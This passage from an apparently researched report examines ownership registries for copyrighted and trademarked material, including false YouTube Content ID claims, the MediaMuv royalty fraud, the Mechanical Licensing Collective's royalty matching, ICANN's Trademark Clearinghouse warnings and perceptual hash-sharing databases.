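Even if the average were correct, Campbell could learn little from it about her own risk. Most of the 6 million claims presumably concern music that Vydia's clients own. If a musician performs a public-domain song herself and has licensed the performance to nobody, a claim on it is almost certainly false.

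### A removal request over "Bre Petrunko"

In October 2026, the writer and musician Samantha Shokin found that one of her videos had disappeared from YouTube. Gault (2026) reported in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, for the news site 404 Media, that the video was a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko", which she had recorded during the pandemic. It had drawn 125,000 views in four years. Media Nov Records, a company she had never dealt with, had told YouTube that it owned the recording.

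Media Nov had sent a formal removal request, and Shokin's channel received a strike, which a Content ID claim cannot cause, according to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*. She sent two counter-notices, but YouTube rejected both, saying it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" for filing. The claimant's deadline for going to court starts only if YouTube accepts a counter-notice. YouTube told her to contact the copyright holder, meaning Media Nov. Although YouTube says it cannot judge ownership, its rejections left Media Nov's ownership claim in place.

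Media Nov describes itself as a distributor and advertises automated takedowns and "AI-powered content recognition". It told 404 Media that it runs 500 YouTube channels. The reporters looked at four and found hundreds of videos of looping electronic music over AI-generated pictures. Media Nov's website lists 1996 as its founding year, but Novaknown reports that the Irish company register dates it to 10 October 2025, several years after Shokin made her recording.

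Nobody at Media Nov answered Shokin until 404 Media wrote to the company. According to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), Media Nov then asked her for original audio files, evidence of the recording session and publication dates. Minutes later it withdrew the request because, it said, the video had "not generated revenue or received views". The video came back about a day later. Public complaint, which Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein describe in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) as one of the main ways creators challenge the platform's power over them, worked for Shokin because a journalist took up her case.

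Media Nov never explained which work in its catalogue had matched Shokin's, and its claim may have been a mistake rather than fraud. The sample company Loopmasters had sold Shokin's voice in a pack of folk samples, at first without her knowledge, and dozens of dance tracks used it. If one of those tracks was in Media Nov's catalogue, its software could have correctly found the same voice in both recordings and then treated the older one as the copy. Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer, imagined a similar scenario when he spoke to 404 Media, in which a small, understaffed company sends automatic requests for tracks that its clients supposedly own.

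The company also said it held "certain rights" in the music and mentioned the Bulgarian composer Philip Koutev, who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. An arrangement of a traditional song can have its own copyright even if the song is in the public domain. But rights in Koutev's arrangement would not have made Media Nov the owner of Shokin's recording.

### MediaMuv's 50,000 songs

In the largest prosecuted fraud of this kind, which did not require AI, Jose Teran and Webster Batista Fernandez set up a company, MediaMuv, to collect YouTube royalties on music they did not own. They claimed more than 50,000 song titles and received about $23.4 million, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023).

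The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2023) describes their method. Over nearly five years, the pair paid between five and eight people to search YouTube for unmonetised songs, using a browser application that identified them. They then claimed the songs through a third-party company that already had access to Content ID. When someone objected, Teran replied that MediaMuv had contracts and offered to continue the discussion "in front of a federal judge". New Times Broward-Palm Beach reported that a Twitter account was publicly naming the men as content thieves by January 2018. They were not indicted until November 2021.

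The average song brought in about $470 over the period, or less than $100 a year. Few owners would hire a lawyer over that amount, and many had not monetised their songs, so no drop in income would have alerted them. Some of the artists were famous; KJZZ's *Scottsdale man sentenced for stealing $23 million in YouTube music royalties* (2023) names Daddy Yankee and Julio Iglesias.

The court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46. Prosecutors then asked victims to come forward, and roughly 800 artists did, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. The court ordered the men to repay $3,365,352.85, about a seventh of what they had taken. Most of the victims lived outside the United States and some may never have heard of the case, so the unclaimed six-sevenths isn't evidence that they didn't care. It suggests that few wrong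 claims would come to light without a criminal conviction and a public appeal. MediaMuv would have looked reliable if judged only by the number of claims it had itself accepted as invalid.

### Whoever registers first

Musicians do not have to register a recording with YouTube to own it, but Content ID recognises only the owners in its database. Campbell had not supplied a reference file, so Murphy Rider's was the only one, and the system treated her own videos as the copies. If she had supplied one, his would have conflicted with an existing entry.

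A musician who has not registered her recordings therefore cannot catch people who reuse them, and somebody else can register the recordings as their own. MediaMuv's employees spent their days looking for unregistered recordings. A great many may remain, given how many independent recordings drew no claim in the audit.

LaManna said that Campbell's music was still missing from the databases after the affair. But a musician in Campbell's position usually has to pay a distributor to add her music to Content ID. Murphy Rider and MediaMuv both got access through companies that YouTube had already approved, despite the limits on access that YouTube defends as a barrier to abuse.

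### Checks at registration

Distributors could ask for proof of identity before they accept a customer. This would deter people who open throwaway accounts, but it would take an honest musician a few minutes and perhaps remove the privacy of a stage name. It would not have stopped MediaMuv, which used fake names and stolen identities.

Asking for proof of ownership is more demanding. Hypebot's *AI Music Disputes Need More Than a Label* (2026) advises artists to keep source files, version histories and records of consent. Media Nov demanded similar material from Shokin after taking down her video, but YouTube could have asked Media Nov for it first. A singer who films herself on a phone may have only the video, while a record company has contracts and studio files. Someone must also read the evidence. Suppose that takes twenty minutes at $30 an hour, which would cost $10 a recording. A hit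 would earn that back at once, but an average song in MediaMuv's collection would need more than a month, and an obscure ballad could need years. Some musicians would reasonably decide not to register. Stricter checks could therefore leave more recordings unregistered and open to false claims.

Distributors are also adding fingerprint checks on incoming music. In April 2026 TikTok's distribution service, SoundOn, announced that it would use the fingerprinting company ACRCloud to intercept unauthorised uploads. These checks cost musicians nothing, but they can only compare new music with recordings that someone has already registered. Campbell's recordings were not registered, so a copy of her audio would have passed.

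YouTube has more to compare with because it holds the older videos. Before using a new reference file to generate claims, YouTube could search for matching videos uploaded earlier to other people's channels. That search would have exposed Murphy Rider's file, since the matches that led to claims on Campbell's videos would also have shown that hers were older. It would also have raised questions about many of MediaMuv's songs.

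An older upload does not prove ownership, however. Fans often post a song years before the musician registers it, so rejecting every file that matches an older upload would hurt small artists who register late. YouTube could instead accept the file and let the registrant claim newer videos immediately, but hold claims on older ones until the registrant gave some evidence or the earlier uploader failed to object. Rightful owners who registered late would lose some income from older copies for a while. YouTube would pay most of the cost of searching for older uploads and notifying their uploaders.

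Removal requests would need a similar step, because Media Nov did not have to register anything to take down Shokin's video. YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request* tells claimants to consider whether the material is in the public domain, and says YouTube may ask them to confirm that they have. A careless claimant can just say yes. YouTube could also ask for a copy of the matching work and its release date, which an honest claimant could supply quickly. Media Nov failed to identify any such work, even to a reporter.

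The flood of AI-made music gives distributors another reason to tighten their checks. Spotify is testing a feature that lets artists approve releases before they appear on their profiles. It might have stopped the fake covers in January, but not the YouTube claims in March. Stricter screening also catches real musicians. Gouveia (2026) complains in *The AI Purge Has Begun* that software cannot tell which musicians are human and that real artists are losing their music along with the fakes. A musician who registered through a distributor and was then deleted by mistake might also lose her Content ID registration, which would leave her recordings open to claims by the next person who registered them.

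## The Mechanical Licensing Collective

The Music Modernization Act of 2018 provided for a nonprofit, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), to collect royalties from streaming and download services, pay them to the owners of compositions, and publish a database of those owners. This database is the main American registry of song ownership. Because Congress required it to be public, anyone can search it, unlike the ownership records in Content ID.

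The MLC handles mechanical royalties, which are owed for copying a song. Before 2021, a streaming service had to license songs one at a time. The Act replaced this with a blanket licence, under which a service reports what its customers played and pays for all of it, including songs whose owners are unknown. The MLC then works out who should get the money.

According to the MLC's *Annual Report 2025*, its database held 52.6 million compositions at the end of that year. Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* reports that by June 2026 the database held more than 54 million and the MLC had nearly 90,000 members. Membership is free, unlike the indirect route into Content ID, and a complete copy of the public data costs $25 a month. Streaming services pay the MLC's running costs on top of the royalties. Those costs were $43.9 million in 2025, about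 5 cents per dollar of royalties processed.

The database lists titles, writers, publishers, ownership shares and codes, but no melodies or lyrics. It could help an AI company find out whom to pay for a song, but only after another tool had recognised it.

### From a stream to a payment

Each month the services report which recordings people played and what royalties they owe. The MLC's software compares these reports with the registered compositions. If it finds the right song, the MLC pays the registered owners their shares; otherwise, it holds the money. In the cycle that ended on 16 March 2026, services reported $81.0 million in royalties, and the MLC matched nearly 84% of it on the first attempt, according to its *March 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026).

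The MLC keeps rerunning the unmatched reports against new registrations. Its staff and several outside firms look for links the software missed, and members can search the unmatched recordings and propose links. For royalties from 2021 to 2025, the average match rate rose from an initial 84.5% to 91.9% by March 2026. By then it was 93.9% for 2021, which the MLC had had the most time to match, and 88.6% for 2025.

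These percentages measure money, so they are a poor guide to how many recordings the MLC has matched. More than 95% of the recordings still unmatched have earned less than $1 each, and those have earned 5 or 6 cents on average, according to the MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead Market Share Distributions*. Millions of recordings can therefore remain unmatched even when the MLC has matched more than 90% of the money.

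Chris Castle, a lawyer who represents the Artist Rights Institute, argues in *Summary of ex parte meeting regarding Redesignation of the Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2025) that the MLC would protect the integrity of its database by working as hard on recordings that have earned under $3 as on those that have earned hundreds. Equal effort is hard to justify for royalties alone, because tracing the owner of a recording that has earned 5 cents costs far more than 5 cents. It would make more sense in a registry for checking AI outputs, where the owner of an obscure song has as much interest in being found as the owner of a hit.

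### Recording codes and song codes

Much of the difficulty is linking ISRCs to ISWCs. A label or distributor gives each recording an ISRC and sends it to the streaming services with the title and performer's name, often without the writers' names. The songwriters' side of the industry assigns the composition's ISWC after someone registers the song, which may happen months after the release or never. A streaming service can therefore report an accurate ISRC without having a matching ISWC.

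The codes also don't match one to one. A studio version, a live version and a cover of the same song have different ISRCs but share an ISWC, while a medley has a single ISRC but contains several songs. So somebody has to keep track of which recordings contain which songs.

Where no one has done so, the software relies largely on titles and names, and Fair Trade Music International's *Unmatched royalties* warns that one spelling mistake can leave a song unmatched. Castle recalls that streaming services used to treat Sting's "Fragile (Live)" as a song with an unknown owner, although "(Live)" described only the recording. In 2021 the services gave the MLC their unmatched royalties from 2007 to 2020, worth about $397 million at the final rates. By June 2026 the MLC had paid out 59.6% of that money, so owners could be found for much of it.

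Software can also make incorrect links. Castle complains that the MLC had matched some individual ISRCs to between 18 and 100 of its song codes each, even though the recordings were not medleys. Some of those codes may be duplicate entries for one song, but others are probably mistakes. Hypebot's *Even the Biggest Songs in History Have Metadata Problems* (2026) reports on AI-assisted research that found questionable links in the royalty data for famous songs.

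The match rate does not reveal such errors, because royalties would still count as matched if the software linked Sting's recording to a different song called "Fragile". The rate is therefore closer to a measure of recall than of precision, and Castle asks how many of the matches are correct. He adds that rightsholders cannot undo a wrong link, and that errors spread to streaming services and foreign royalty societies because the MLC exports its data worldwide.

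In 2025 the MLC became a provisional member of CISAC, the international network of royalty societies, which allows it to assign ISWCs itself. That should give more songs a standard code, but someone will still have to connect each code to the right recordings.

### Shares above and below 100%

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe write a song but never write down how they will split its mechanical royalties. Ana registers a 50% share with the MLC, Ben 40% and Chloe 30%, which adds up to 120%. The MLC calls this an overclaim and can put the royalties on hold.

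The MLC's Overclaims Tool lets the three upload documents and message one another. At least one of them must be wrong, but the total doesn't identify who. Cutting every claim by a sixth would bring the total to 100%, but Ana's share would drop to 41.7% even if her original claim was right. If the three find an old email that set the split at 50%, 30% and 20%, Ben and Chloe can correct their entries, and the MLC can pay out $500, $300 and $200. If they cannot agree, they may have to go to court. PRIA's *Copyright Office Keeps Music Royalty Collectives in Place* (2026), a summary of the regulator's latest review, mentions complaints that the tool covers only claims made in the past 90 days.

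Now suppose the writers agree on shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, but Chloe never registers. The MLC pays Ana $500 and Ben $300 and holds Chloe's $200 as unclaimed. It still counts the whole $1,000 as matched, which helps explain why its match rate is higher than the share of royalties it has paid out. In a letter to the U.S. Copyright Office, the MLC (2025) put the match rate at 91.9% and the share paid out at 84.8%.

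Chloe can use another tool to find the song and claim her 20%. An impostor could try the same, and the false claim would not show up as an overclaim because it would bring the total to exactly 100%. Both honest writers and fraudsters can use the public record of unclaimed shares to find money to claim. The MLC has expanded its identity checks and looks for unusual activity in registrations and payments.

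### The money still held

In February 2026 the MLC was still holding $614.9 million collected under the blanket licence. The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* divides it as follows.

| Category | Reason for holding the money | Amount | Share of all royalties processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | Nobody has linked the recording to a registered song | $328.2 million | 7.8% |
| Unclaimed | The MLC knows the song, but nobody has claimed some of its shares | $260.5 million | 6.2% |
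| On hold | Ownership disputes, overclaims, legal holds and checks on payees | $26.2 million | 0.6% |

The total was $519.8 million fourteen months earlier, according to the MLC's *2024 Annual Royalty Recap*. It has grown because the MLC receives royalties every month that it cannot match to an owner, and it has not yet distributed any of the older unmatched royalties to other owners. Matching improved slightly over the same period, with unmatched royalties falling from 8.4% to 7.8% of all royalties processed.

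Only 0.6% of the money is on hold, and known ownership conflicts account for just part of that. The figure doesn't show how many songs are in dispute, and it leaves out false claims that nobody has challenged.

Independent royalty administrators writing on The Trichordist, a musicians' rights blog, complain that about $20 million a month goes unmatched or unclaimed. This is consistent with the results for 2023, when the MLC initially could not pay out $229.5 million, or about $19 million a month. By March 2026 it had reduced that amount to $147.0 million.

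The MLC also searches for particular owners whose royalties it is holding. In 2025 it signed up more than 220 of them and paid them nearly $4 million, an average of about $18,000 each.

### Who gets unclaimed royalties

The Act requires the MLC to hold unmatched and unclaimed royalties for at least three years and eventually distribute whatever is left to known owners according to their market share. According to its *Market Share Distributions*, the MLC plans to start in April 2027 with less than $7 million left over from January 2021, then distribute one more month's leftovers each month.

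Houghton (2026), in *ARTISTS*, urges songwriters to register before April 2027, which he calls a hard deadline. But that date applies only to royalties for January 2021. At the planned pace, the MLC would not distribute unclaimed royalties for January 2024 until April 2030.

The MLC will make a separate calculation for each service and type of subscription:

song's extra payment = leftover royalties × (song's royalties ÷ all songs' royalties)

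By March 2026, the MLC had distributed $593.0 million for 2021 and was still holding $80.3 million in unmatched and unclaimed royalties for that year. Sharing out the $80.3 million would add, on average, about 14 cents to every dollar a song had earned. A songwriter who earned $100 would receive about $14 more, and a publisher whose catalogue earned $50 million would receive about $6.8 million more. Chloe would receive nothing for her missing share, while Ana and Ben would get a small bonus on theirs.

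Registered owners share the leftover money in proportion to their past earnings, so most of it goes to the owners of the biggest catalogues. Houghton says that unregistered independent artists would in effect subsidise them. That is true if most of the leftover money belongs to independents. This seems likely because large publishers employ staff to register songs, but nobody can be sure until the owners come forward. The Act requires publishers to pass at least half of the money to their songwriters, in proportion to how much each writer's songs were used.

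### Ten publishers and four songwriters

Congress set the market-share rule, but the MLC decides how hard to look for missing owners and how much longer to wait after three years. Its board has fourteen voting seats, ten for music publishers and four for songwriters. In June 2026 the publishing arms of Sony, Universal and Warner had one seat each, and the other publisher seats went to independent companies such as Kobalt, Concord and peermusic. Trade groups for publishers, songwriters and streaming services had non-voting seats. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a body is eligible to run the collective only if the owners with the largest share of the licensing market endorse it.

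An article on The Trichordist argues that this gives publishers on the board a reason not to find the rightful owners. A publisher with a fifth of the market would eventually receive about $20 of every $100 in unmatched royalties for somebody else's songs, and could keep up to $10 after paying its songwriters. If the MLC found the owner, the publisher would get nothing. The publisher does want its own songs matched, because it would then collect the full $100.

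The incentive is real, but there is limited evidence that it has affected the MLC's matching. Publishers save little by cutting the matching budget, since the streaming services pay for it. The services have spent a quarter of a billion dollars setting up and running the MLC, according to DIMA's *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026). The MLC has searched for the owners of the 2021 royalties for about six years, twice the legal minimum. The committee that oversees unclaimed royalties has five songwriters and five publishers, although the board is not evenly split.

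A dispute over songwriters who reclaim their rights offers better evidence of capture. American law lets authors end certain copyright transfers after several decades, with an exception for works already derived from the original. The MLC's policy relied on that exception and would have left some streaming royalties with the former publisher. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) ruled that the exception does not apply to the blanket licence and told the MLC to change its payments and correct earlier ones. The policy may have been an honest reading of a difficult law, but it favoured publishers, who hold most of the votes, and the regulator had to step in to change it.

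### The 2026 review

The Copyright Office must review the MLC's designation every five years and can give the job to another body. The first review began in January 2024 and ended in June 2026, when the Office kept the MLC in place. The Office received more than sixty comments, and most strongly supported the MLC and its counterpart for the streaming services (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026). People who run a system or are paid by it are more likely to comment than songwriters who have never heard of it, so the comments are weaker evidence about the people the MLC has failed to reach.

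The MLC's main defence is that anyone owed royalties can now search the data on unmatched songs. In its submission to the review, the MLC (2024) argued that this access had eliminated the "black box", the industry's term for royalties whose owners nobody has identified. Castle and Houghton still use the term because the money has not reached its owners. But a songwriter with a missing payment can at least look for it, which is more than Content ID offers a musician whose recordings drew no claim.

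Castle asked the Office to renew the designation only on conditions, including match rates comparable to the 93% that Canada's CMRRA reports. By March 2026 the MLC had passed 93% for 2021 and 2022 but not for later years, and the two bodies may not measure match rates in the same way. Castle also objected to the MLC's investments, arguing that the law does not authorise them and asking who would bear a loss. The MLC held $1.2 billion in publicly traded securities at the end of 2023, according to its tax return, and had reported unrealised losses in 2021 and 2022. It answers that it must pay interest on unmatched royalties at a federal rate and that its advisers think US Treasury securities alone would probably earn too little.

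The Office called the blanket licence's administration "a great success" and recommended that the MLC improve its database tools, its disclosure of match-rate data and the transparency of its investments. The next review is due to begin in January 2029. By then, on the current schedule, the MLC will have distributed the leftover royalties from 2021 and most of those from 2022.

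## The Trademark Clearinghouse

Unlike streaming services, which report to the MLC after people have played a song, companies that sell domain names have to consult a shared database before they complete a sale. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, set up this database, the Trademark Clearinghouse, in March 2013, shortly before it began adding hundreds of new domain endings, such as .guru and .clothing, to older ones like .com. Each new ending has an operator, and competing retailers called registrars sell names under it to the public. ICANN requires all of these operators and registrars to use the Clearinghouse.

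The Clearinghouse is meant to discourage cybersquatting, which is registering in bad faith a domain name identical or confusingly similar to someone else's trade mark. A cybersquatter may want to sell the name to the mark's owner at a high price, or to show advertisements to people looking for the brand.

In earlier launches, trademark owners could register names early, but there was no common check on their marks. According to Domain Name Wire, a trade publication, about 20,000 early registrations under .info, which launched in 2001, later turned out to be invalid. The Clearinghouse checks each mark once, in advance, and that check applies to every new domain ending.

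### From a trade mark to a warning

An owner submits a mark that a national or regional office has registered, a court has validated, or a law or treaty protects, such as the Red Cross emblem. At the time of ICANN's reviews, the accountancy firm Deloitte verified the marks and IBM ran the database. The basic fee was $150 per mark per year, according to *Independent Review of Trademark Clearinghouse (TMCH) Services* (Liu, Rafert and Seim, 2017), which ICANN commissioned. Operators also pay a fee for each domain ending, and registrars pay for the software that queries the database.

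When a new domain ending launches, its operator must first hold a Sunrise period, in which only verified trademark owners who have shown that they use their marks can register matching names. The period lasts at least 30 days if the operator gives 30 days' notice, and at least 60 days if not. Owners with trademarks on the same word may have to bid against each other for the name.

General sales follow, and for at least the first 90 days the warning system operates:

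1. A customer asks a registrar for a name, and the registrar finds out whether it matches a recorded mark.
2. If it does, the registrar fetches the record from the central database and shows the customer the mark, its country, the goods or services it covers and the owner's contact details.
3. The customer must actively confirm that they want to continue, and can then complete the purchase.
4. The Clearinghouse notifies the owner of the mark that someone has registered the name.

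After the 90 days, owners can keep receiving these notifications free, but customers see no more warnings.

In November 2016 the database held 41,601 records, of which 33,523 were current and verified. Tens of millions of trademarks are in force worldwide, so the database covered well below 1% of them. About 1,700 owners and agents used the Clearinghouse. Half of them had recorded only one mark, while the largest user had recorded more than 5,000. Unlike Content ID, the Clearinghouse is open to anyone with an eligible mark, but a small business has to decide whether the protection is worth an annual fee.

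Larger owners also make more use of Sunrise. Among eligible owners who eventually registered their marks as domain names under a new ending, 38% of those with ten or more marks had used a Sunrise period at least once, compared with 17.7% of those with one. Price may be part of the reason. ICANN's *RPM PDP Phase 1 Final Report* (2020) cites accounts of operators that charged trade mark owners far more during Sunrise than they later charged the public.

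### 1.8 million warnings

Liu and colleagues studied IBM's log of every record that registrars downloaded between October 2013 and February 2016. They treated each download as one attempt to register a name. They excluded downloads by ICANN's monitoring system and by two registrars that seemed to be downloading records in bulk.

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that triggered a warning | 1,810,546 | 100% |
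| Abandoned | 1,696,862 | 93.7% |
| Completed | 113,684 | 6.3% |
| Completed and later disputed | 346 | 0.3% of completed |

Many people look up a domain name and don't buy it, even without a warning, so the 93.7% doesn't measure how much cybersquatting the warnings prevented. If 90% of the customers who were warned would have given up anyway, about 181,000 attempts would have ended in a purchase without the warnings, so the warnings stopped about 67,000. If only half would have given up anyway, the warnings stopped about 792,000. Both percentages are invented. The reviewers asked 54 registrars for data to find the real percentage, but only one registrar supplied any.

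The number of abandoned attempts in the log is also higher than the number of people who gave up. If a customer saw the warning on Monday and bought the name on Tuesday, the reviewers' method would probably count one abandoned attempt and one completed attempt. Any bulk downloads left in the data also count as abandoned attempts.

The log also doesn't record why anyone wanted a domain name, so it doesn't separate a cybersquatter who backed out from a baker who misunderstood the notice.

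The months after the warnings stopped offer a better test of whether they deterred cybersquatters. Liu and colleagues found that trade mark owners disputed 0.24% of the matching names that other people registered during the warning period, but only 0.13% of those registered in the next 90 days. If the warnings had been holding back many cybersquatters, that share should have risen. The later names had slightly less time to attract a dispute, and the most tempting ones may already have been taken. Even so, there is no sign that cybersquatters were waiting for the warnings to end.

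ICANN's volunteers accepted in 2020 that the number of uncompleted registrations "is not evidence of a deterrent effect". They recommended that registrars report at least once a year how many warnings they send, but those counts would not provide a baseline. A registrar could measure the effect by withholding the warning from a random sample of customers, but ICANN's rules require it to warn them all.

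### Smart, hotel, love

The ten marks that registrars downloaded most often, each between 13,000 and 15,200 times, were smart, forex, hotel, one, love, cloud, nyc, london, abc and luxury. Cartier and Condé Nast had recorded "love", and the American Academy of Ophthalmology had recorded "one". The counts include downloads by the two registrars suspected of bulk copying, but bulk copying would probably raise the counts for all marks, so it wouldn't explain why ordinary words came first.

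An ordinary word can be a legitimate trade mark. The law protects it for particular goods or services, usually in a particular country, so Amazon can own "Fire" for a tablet while a restaurant uses the same name. Research cited by a member of the group behind ICANN's 2020 review found that 81.3% of the most commonly used English words were registered as single-word trade marks in the United States. The Clearinghouse records the goods and country for each mark but ignores them when it looks for a match. Amazon's mark therefore gave Amazon the same early rights to fire.plumbing as to a name under an ending for electronics.

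The University of Texas, which had recorded "Texas" for education, could claim texas.camera in the same way. Texas College could not have used a mark on its full name to claim texas.college, because the system compares marks only with the part of a domain name before the dot.

Domain Name Wire found many more such words, including pizza, bank, party and auto. Some entered the Clearinghouse through logos. An American company could not register "domains" as a trade mark for selling domain names, but it could register a logo containing the word, and the Clearinghouse accepted a word from a logo if the word was prominent and clearly separable from the design. The publication concluded that most of the words came from companies protecting real brands. A few seemed to come from speculators who wanted valuable names early. Two applicants for new domain endings and their lawyer obtained the names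 finance, money, realestate, cloud and luxury in one operator's first Sunrise.

An honest customer sees the same notice no matter what kind of owner recorded the word. Even some experienced domain traders told Domain Name Wire that they had given up on a name because they thought the notice barred them from registering it, or because going ahead didn't seem worth the trouble.

Outsiders cannot count the common words in the database because it is closed to the public. Domain Name Wire discovered entries by trying to buy names and seeing which ones produced a warning. The lack of public access is a weakness compared with the MLC's database, where anyone can look up an entry and question it. ICANN's volunteers discussed proposals for wider access, but none won enough support.

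They also did not agree to limit owners of dictionary words to endings related to their goods. The group would change a rule only with "wide support", so when it was divided, the existing rules, which favoured owners, stayed in place. Operators may still set such a limit for their own Sunrise periods. An operator of .food, for example, could refuse an early claim to pizza.food based on a "pizza" trade mark for surgical equipment, one of the records Domain Name Wire describes.

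### What exact matching misses

The Clearinghouse detects only exact matches, with small allowances for characters that domain names can't contain. The mark "Widget Inc" matches widgetinc and widget-inc, but not widgetsinc, widgetinc-repairs or a misspelling. To see how much this misses, Liu and colleagues drew a random sample of 7,661 marks, a quarter of the verified marks in the Latin alphabet. They generated every variant of certain kinds and looked for registrations of each under the new endings.

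| Type of name | Example for "widget" | Share of the strings tested | Share of registrations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | widget | 1.5% | 17.9% |
| Plural | widgets | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Missing letter | wdget | 11.1% | 23.2% |
| Neighbouring key | eidget | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| Swapped letters | wigdet | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| Doubled letter | widdget | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| "Buy" or "cheap" added | buywidget | 5.2% | 0.2% |

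People registered exact matches about twelve times as often as they would have by picking from these strings at random. Plurals and missing letters were about twice as common as chance would suggest, and the other variants were less common. Many of the variants were probably coincidences, since removing a letter from one word often produces another. Trade mark owners disputed only 86 of 785,747 variant names registered by others, or about one in 9,000. The reviewers concluded that wider matching might bring owners little benefit while discouraging honest customers.

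The low number of disputes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Clearinghouse doesn't notify owners about most variants, and they can't dispute names they never hear of. The test also left out names that combine a brand with its product, such as apple-computer, which seem especially likely to mislead. The researchers left them out because the trade mark categories in the database were too broad to show which product words belonged to which brand.

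Each mark produced about 75 variants, so matching every variant of the 33,523 verified marks would have put about 2.5 million strings on the warning list. Many would have been ordinary words or other companies' names.

ICANN already allows one limited extension, in which an owner can add up to 50 names per mark if a court or dispute panel has previously found them abusive. These are variants that cybersquatters have actually used, and a person has already judged each one.

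Brand owners on ICANN's review group called exact matching too limited. Opponents of broader matching pointed to the cost, the risk to honest customers and the common words already in the database. The group kept the exact-match rule, arguing that it discouraged cybersquatters and that nothing showed it was turning away many honest customers. The second argument is weak, because the group also said it could not determine how many honest customers the warnings put off.

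### The 2026 application round

In 2026, ICANN invited applications for new domain endings for the first time since 2012, according to the Trademark Clearinghouse's *TMCH x Com Laude white paper* (2026). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin expects evaluation, contracts and technical launch to take about 18 months, so the first Sunrise periods will probably not begin before late 2027.

The basic system stays the same, with exact matching, Sunrise and at least 90 days of warnings. The main changes are to the warning, because ICANN's volunteers had found that it intimidated or confused some customers. A draft of ICANN's *Trademark Clearinghouse Rights Protection Mechanism Requirements* (2026), published in February, includes new wording. Customers will read that they may be entitled to the name, depending on how they plan to use it, and that many countries check only the formalities before registering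 a trade mark. Registrars must show the notice in English and in the language of the customer's contract, whereas until now they only had to provide the English version.

The draft also makes it easier to remove a Sunrise registration that relied on a bad record. If the Clearinghouse finds a record invalid, the operator must immediately suspend the name, then restore it if the owner successfully challenges the finding or delete it otherwise. This addresses a problem also found in Content ID, where one false entry supports many later claims. But somebody still has to challenge the entry first, and few people can do that while the database is closed.

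Warning information will also now last twelve months instead of 48 hours. The shorter limit caused trouble when customers ordered domain names before a domain ending launched. The customer's confirmation must normally be less than a week old when the registration takes effect.

ICANN's volunteers also recommended a contractual reliability standard for the central database after several operators reported outages. Hundreds of companies must consult the database before a sale, so its failures affect them all.

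### Warning instead of blocking

When a domain name matches a trademark in the Clearinghouse, the customer decides whether to register it anyway. The customer knows what the name is for, so a plumber who wants texans.plumbing can see that the matching mark belongs to a football team and go ahead. Content ID instead acts on a match automatically, and an uploader who disagrees has to object afterward.

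The warning also has a legal effect. A customer who continues declares that they have read the notice and that, to the best of their knowledge, the name will not infringe the listed marks. This declaration makes it harder for a cybersquatter to claim ignorance later.

If the owner objects, the dispute goes to outside decision-makers. Under the main procedure, the owner must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark and that the holder registered and used the name in bad faith. A panel can cancel the name or transfer it to the owner. A faster, cheaper procedure can only suspend the name. Owners filed about 17,500 disputes under the two procedures in 2014 and 2015, mostly over .com names, and won 80% of them.

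These procedures apply only to names that people go on to register. Someone who abandons a name after a warning has nothing to appeal, and the dispute figures don't include the lost registration. A warning is milder than a block, but it can have much the same effect if the customer is cautious and other names are cheap.

Operators also sell blocking to trademark owners who want more than a warning. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists optional services such as GlobalBlock and AdultBlock, which prevent anyone from registering a protected name under the participating domain endings.

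ICANN also created a procedure against operators that seek to profit from systematically selling infringing names. By November 2020 nobody had filed a complaint under it. Operators may have behaved well, or the procedure may be too demanding, since it is expensive and requires proof of a substantial pattern of bad faith. ICANN's volunteers found no evidence of a single main reason for the lack of complaints. Trade mark owners have pursued the people who registered names rather than the companies that sold them.

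## Hash lists shared between platforms

When a domain name matches an entry in the Trademark Clearinghouse, the customer can see the mark. A registry of terrorist videos or private nude photographs could not show its entries, because circulating them would do the harm the registry exists to prevent. Companies instead share hashes to help one another find such files. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that began in 2017 as a project of Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, runs a hash database for terrorist and violent extremist material. StopNCII (short for "non-consensual intimate images"), which the British charity SWGfL created with Meta in 2021, lets people protect intimate images of themselves.

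### How a picture becomes a code

The entries in GIFCT's database are perceptual hashes, according to GIFCT's *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022). Much like audio fingerprints for music, perceptual hashes for pictures tolerate small edits that defeat exact hashing. Meta's open-source PDQ, a widely used design, shrinks a picture to a small grey square and takes 256 measurements of its broad patterns of light and dark. It records a 1 for each measurement above the median and a 0 for each of the others. Resizing or compressing the picture barely affects those patterns, so only a few of the 256 digits change.

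The software then counts the positions where two codes differ, known as the Hamming distance, and reports a match if the count is at or below a threshold. The invented codes below have 16 digits.

| Picture | Code | Digits that differ from the listed code |
|---|---|---|
| Listed picture | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| Copy saved at lower quality | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 |
| Copy with a large caption added | 1001 0110 1010 0111 | 4 |
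| Different photograph with a similar layout | 1010 0011 1100 0101 | 3 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 0111 0010 1100 | 9 |

A threshold of 2 catches the lower-quality copy but misses the captioned one. Raising it to 4 catches both copies but also flags the different photograph. No threshold catches both copies without that false match.

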